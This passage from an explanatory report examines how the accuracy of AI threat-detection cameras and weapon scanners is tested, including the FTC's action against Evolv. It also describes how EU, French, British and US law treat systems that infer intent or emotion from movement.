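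| Claim about the false-alarm rate | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| below 1% | 300 |
| below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| below 9 in a million | about 333,000 |

The last claim needs about 527,000 cases if one false alarm occurs and about 700,000 if two occur. The cases must also be independent. A video of 333,000 frames might show only a few hundred people, and a month of footage from a commuter station shows many of the same people every day. The rule applies to each group separately, so a test with 300 wheelchair users and no false alarms shows only that their false alarm rate is probably below 1%.

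Such a test need not be expensive. The operator can run the software for a few weeks without sending alerts to anyone who might act on them. Because real attacks are so rare, staff can assume that anyone who set off no alert was harmless, and check only the alerts. A vendor can therefore test its claim of a very low false-alarm rate before anyone is stopped.

### What staged threats leave unknown

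Measuring misses is much harder, because testers have to stage the attacks. If a system detects all 60 staged attacks, the rule of three gives a miss rate below 5%, but only for attacks like the staged ones.

Staged tests work fairly well for weapon scanners, because a knife has the same size and metal whoever carries it. But a gesture detector is tested on the actor's own movements. An actor told to look aggressive may exaggerate, and he is not frightened, drunk or trying to avoid notice. Testers can ask actors to hide their intentions, but they are still guessing how an attacker would do it. Real attackers may also change their behaviour once they learn what the cameras look for. No staged test can show how many attackers would give no sign.

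Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI system in one school district identified six real firearms. Those are important finds, but nobody can calculate the system's hit rate without knowing how many guns it missed.

### The case against Evolv

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, took the scanner company Evolv to court over its accuracy claims. Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner, not a camera system, and uses electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and material of hidden objects. The FTC said the scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states. It also said Evolv had advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%.

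The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%, which was double the earlier rate, according to KSL. A vendor could truthfully quote the hit rate from a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from a less sensitive one, so buyers should insist on both figures from the same setting.

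The complaint also concerned a test that Evolv had described as fully independent. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv worked with the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security to design the experiment and remove negative findings from the report. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version and withheld a 52-page one, which became public by mistake. The longer version showed that the scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives.

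Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court approved the order on 5 December 2024. Under the terms in FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about matters such as weapon detection, false alarms and test results only if they are not misleading and it has reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have carried out the tests objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate.

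The order also let some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had already seen how the scanner performed. It does not set a minimum accuracy or require Evolv to publish error rates.

In a trial of weapon scanners in the New York subway between July and October 2024, 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. About 4% of scans were false alarms. If each knife set off an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct. The figures do not show how many weapons the scanners missed.

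### Standards for testing since then

In Britain, no government test has yet replaced i-LIDS. The Home Office stopped distributing the videos in November 2014. Testing of systems that watch closed areas continued for a time, but BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme* reports that the programme has shut down. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which ran it, planned to consult on a replacement until April 2025. The NPSA still has a testing process for other equipment, which Garrett Metal Detectors (2026) announced in September 2026 that its Paragon weapons detector had completed. A school choosing a detector should still ask for its hit rate and false-alarm rate.

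SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026) reports that Evolv's bag scanner now has the same US federal anti-terrorism designation as its walk-through scanner. The SAFETY Act limits the damages a company can owe if its product fails during a terrorist attack. The law is meant to encourage companies to develop such products, but it also moves part of the cost of a miss from the vendor to the victims.

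The most relevant new standard is *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*, published in February 2026 by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment. It sets out how to test and grade software that analyses video in real time. It includes scenarios taken from i-LIDS and separate procedures for videos with and without a record of the correct answers. Countries whose standards bodies belong to the European electrical committee CENELEC must adopt it by 30 April 2027 and withdraw any conflicting national standards by 30 April 2029.

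The standard has test criteria for ten functions, including detecting intrusion, unattended objects, movement in the wrong direction and loitering, but none for detecting gestures or violent acts. So a city that wants to know how often raised arms will set off a false alarm has to write its own test into the contract.

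## What does the law say about inferring intent from movement?

Cities that write a false-alarm test into their contracts do so voluntarily. Lawmakers have mostly regulated the data a system uses, its purpose and who checks its alerts. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is unusual in explicitly mentioning intentions.

### Intentions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on those it calls high-risk and leaves most others alone. Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as AI "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Software that uses such data to predict that someone is about to attack is therefore legally an emotion recognition system, even if the person is calm.

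The EU AI Act defines biometric data broadly, as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics (*Recital 44*). Unlike Britain's Data Protection Act, it does not require that the data can identify the person. Joint positions taken from camera footage probably qualify, although a vendor could argue that a stick figure with no link to the original picture is no longer personal data.

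Recital 18 of the EU AI Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the concept of emotion recognition. It also excludes the "mere detection" of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements, unless they are used to identify or infer emotions. A recital is an explanatory paragraph that helps judges interpret an EU law but creates no duties.

### Raised arms, reported two ways

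Suppose a station in the EU installs software that detects raised arms and sends the alert "arms raised, platform 2". The software only detects a visible gesture, so recital 18 of the AI Act puts it outside the definition of an emotion recognition system. The vendor then changes the alert to "aggression, platform 2". If that word refers to anger or to a plan to attack, the system now infers an emotion or intention, and the Act treats it as high-risk, even though the camera, the program and the false-alarm rate have not changed.

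Changing the label back would not necessarily remove the duties, because the Act's definition depends on a system's purpose, as shown by the vendor's instructions and sales material as well as the product. A vendor that advertised its "arms raised" alert as a way to spot aggression would find it hard to rely on the exclusion.

A station that, like Transport for London, used raised arms as a proxy for aggression would be a harder case. A regulator could argue that the station uses the gesture to infer emotion. The station could reply that the supervisor, not the software, makes the inference. It could add that recital 18 leaves gesture detection out of the definition of emotion recognition unless it is used to infer emotions, so using a gesture to infer an intention still falls outside the definition. This last argument is weak, because Article 3(39) covers intentions and an article prevails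 over a recital.

"Aggression" can also mean an act. An alert for a punch, like those in Mannheim, describes a movement any bystander could see, so it probably falls outside the definition. Vendors therefore have a reason to choose literal labels to avoid the duties.

### Workplaces, schools, police and borders

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the ban does not protect customers in a workplace, but that operators must make sure the software does not also read the staff's emotions. An aggression detector on a station platform, for example, would have to ignore the drivers and cleaners it films.

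A school that wanted to detect angry pupils would have to rely on the safety exception. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit that exception to protecting life and health, so it might cover preventing assaults but not theft. Software that detects only guns does not infer emotions, so it is outside the ban.

The EU AI Act lets police and border authorities use emotion recognition as a high-risk system, a concern that Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* raised in 2024. The Act's high-risk uses also include polygraphs and similar tools in police or border work, and software that assesses the security risk a traveller poses. The Act separately bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but software that reacts to what a person does on camera can usually fall outside this ban. An automated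 version of the American SPOT programme could therefore be lawful in an EU airport if it met the requirements for high-risk systems.

This is hard to reconcile with Recital 44 of the EU AI Act, in which legislators expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. They noted that people express emotion differently across cultures and that even one person's expressions vary. Yet they banned the systems only where an employer or a school has power over the people it watches, although a traveller in a security queue can hardly refuse either.

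None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review that month, reports the change. The duties will now apply to emotion recognition and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already need safety approval, which could include some robots, from 2 August 2028.

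### France's closed list, and its extensions

Under France's Olympic law of May 2023, camera software may flag only eight kinds of event, none of which is an emotion or an intention. The law bans face recognition and any other processing of biometric data, which in French law means data that can identify someone. An alert may only draw an operator's attention and cannot by itself justify a decision about a person.

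More than sixty deputies challenged the law, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). The Conseil, which can strike down laws before they take effect, accepted the camera experiment on condition that the prefect, the state's local representative, ends any authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

The experiment was due to finish in March 2025. Parliament tried to prolong it through a bill on transport security, but the Conseil struck out the extension that April because it was unrelated to the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that opposes the technology, cited that decision in a later submission to the Conseil. Because the ruling did not address the merits, supporters tried again in the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which extended the experiment to 2027.

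Their case was partly practical. A deputy who had held hearings on the 2030 bill told an Assemblée nationale committee that there had been too little time before the Paris Games, and gave the software as her first example. Another Assemblée nationale report on the bill recalled the sabotage of several high-speed railway lines the night before the 2024 opening ceremony. The sabotage is a better argument for detecting people in closed areas, which the software did fairly well, than for detecting falls or weapons.

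The RIPOST law followed in July 2026. On 14 August the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of it and struck down several provisions, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reports. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) sets out what Article 50 now allows:

- The experiment runs until 2030.
- Authorities can use the software around buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious attacks on people, where previously there had to be an event.
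- Each authorisation can last three months, and they can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

A minister will list the eligible places by order, but had not done so when La Quadrature wrote in September. The group describes no change to the eight triggers. But these are set by decree, not in the 2023 law, so under that scheme a government could add fighting after consulting the data-protection regulator, without a new vote in Parliament.

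Supporters can point out that attacks also happen outside large events such as concerts, and that the courts can still review each authorisation. La Quadrature replies that officials already interpret "risk" very loosely, citing it to justify the software at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches, and that renewable authorisations could become almost permanent. It calls the series of extensions a strategy of small steps. Some Assemblée nationale deputies proposed excluding political and trade-union demonstrations. Another amendment cited the risk that poorly audited software could treat people unequally without any legal basis.

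The longer periods also mean that a false-alarm rate staff can tolerate for a fortnight becomes a permanent workload at a site monitored all year. La Quadrature asks whether the evaluation committee, which counted the alerts in 2024, will continue. Without it, the public may not learn how many future alerts are false.

A joint committee of the two chambers removed an amendment that would have given shops a legal basis for using software, such as Veesion's, that looks for shoplifting gestures.

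### Britain's "inferential" technology

In Britain, the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), open from December 2025 to February 2026, asked in its second question whether new rules should cover "inferential" technology. The Home Office defined this as technology that analyses the body and its movements to infer things such as emotions or actions. Its examples included polygraphs, software that detects collapsed or injured people, and cameras that alert the police when someone repeatedly paces at a known suicide spot. It also mentioned spotting behaviour associated with crime.

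British law, like the EU's data-protection law, defines biometric data by its ability to identify a unique individual, so a program that flags a pacing man without knowing who he is may fall outside any rule written for biometrics. Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, told the government that the proposed scope was unclear, including for inferential technology.

The government replied on 4 November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a law on biometrics, face recognition "and similar technologies" that would cover the police and other public bodies. An independent watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Forces would also need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.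 How far these rules will apply to software that infers intent depends on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not presented by mid-November.

EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government wants systems to be properly evaluated and based on "sound science". Applied strictly, that condition would be hard for an intent detector to meet, because American auditors found little evidence for SPOT's list of signs. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics, supports the government's plan, but in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks who will judge whether each technology works and how officials will measure necessity and proportionality.

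The government can partly justify face recognition because police would use it only where they believe wanted people could be present. Gesture detection has no equivalent of a list of wanted people because it is meant to find people nobody already suspects.

### When an American officer acts on an alert

In the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may briefly stop someone on "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific facts that suggest a crime, and may frisk a person they reasonably believe is armed. An arrest requires stronger grounds, called probable cause, which the Supreme Court has refused to express as a percentage.

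In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police had unlawfully frisked a suspect at a Miami bus stop, even though they found a gun. An anonymous caller, whom officers could not question, had said that a young man there in a plaid shirt was carrying one. The caller described his clothes correctly, but that did not show that the caller knew about a hidden gun. The Court also refused to relax the rule for tips about firearms. A camera alert is better evidence in one respect, because officers can look at the picture. The Court left open whether the same protection applies in schools and airports, and since *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) school staff have needed only reasonable grounds to search a pupil.

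The closest precedent for a machine's mistake is a 2014 federal appeals court ruling about a misread number plate. In 2009 a camera on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and matched it to a stolen truck. Officers ordered her out of her car at gunpoint and handcuffed her before anyone compared her plate with the alert. The court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful, because the officers could have checked first. That reasoning suits a gun alert, where someone can zoom in on the object, but it is less helpful with an alert about intent, which nothing in the picture could confirm or refute.

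Courts have also ruled on police stops that followed alerts from microphones that report gunshots. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), another appeals court upheld such a stop, but it also relied on emergency calls and other facts, and doubted that one alert alone would be enough. In *State v. Nimmer* (2022), Wisconsin's highest court upheld a stop where officers reached the scene within about a minute and found one man, who walked away faster and turned one side of his body away from them. An alert can thus give an ambiguous movement more weight in court, although a harmless person might also react that way when police arrive.

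*Florida v. Harris* (2013) may help camera vendors most. A drug-detection dog had twice reacted to a man's truck, and neither search turned up a drug it was trained to find. Florida's highest court wanted records of the dog's mistakes in the field. The US Supreme Court held instead that good results in controlled tests can be enough to justify a search, unless the defendant undermines them. A vendor could make the same argument for a camera. But the dog sniffs a vehicle that police have already stopped, while a school camera watches thousands of pupils who have given no reason for suspicion, so real threats are far rarer among those pupils than drugs are among the stopped vehicles.

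Officers usually act on what a dispatcher tells them. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), they may rely on another department's notice, but the stop is lawful only if the people who issued it had reasonable suspicion. The Kenwood lawsuit could test how that rule applies when some of the people in the chain have already cancelled the alert.

The usual remedy for an unlawful stop is to exclude the evidence from trial, which doesn't help someone who was carrying only a bag of crisps and is never charged. That person has to sue, and officers are often immune from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

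State rules on gun-detection software have tended to cover its purchase. A Kansas bill in 2024 offered schools up to $5 million for products already used in at least 30 states and able to recognise at least 300 types of firearm. Those conditions favour an established vendor but set no limit on false alarms. New York's education department banned face recognition in schools in 2023 and left decisions about other biometric tools to local districts.

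### How many false alarms the rules allow

None of these rules sets a maximum number of false alarms. From December 2027 the AI Act will require "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems, and vendors will have to declare their accuracy figures in the instructions, but those figures could come from staged scenes. Britain's planned bias tests would not limit false alarms either, since software that wrongly flagged 10% of every group would treat them all equally. Berlin reportedly wants three in four alarms to be genuine, but that is a political target and not a legal requirement.

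The AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work, but it does not require a second reviewer for an alert about someone's intentions. Designers must help reviewers notice when they are trusting the software too much, but the Act does not require them to show that reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

Legislators have a reason not to set a single limit on false alarms, since the acceptable rate depends on the response to an alarm. They could still require operators to publish how many people they stopped and how many of them posed no threat. The AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but police and border systems go into a section the public cannot see.
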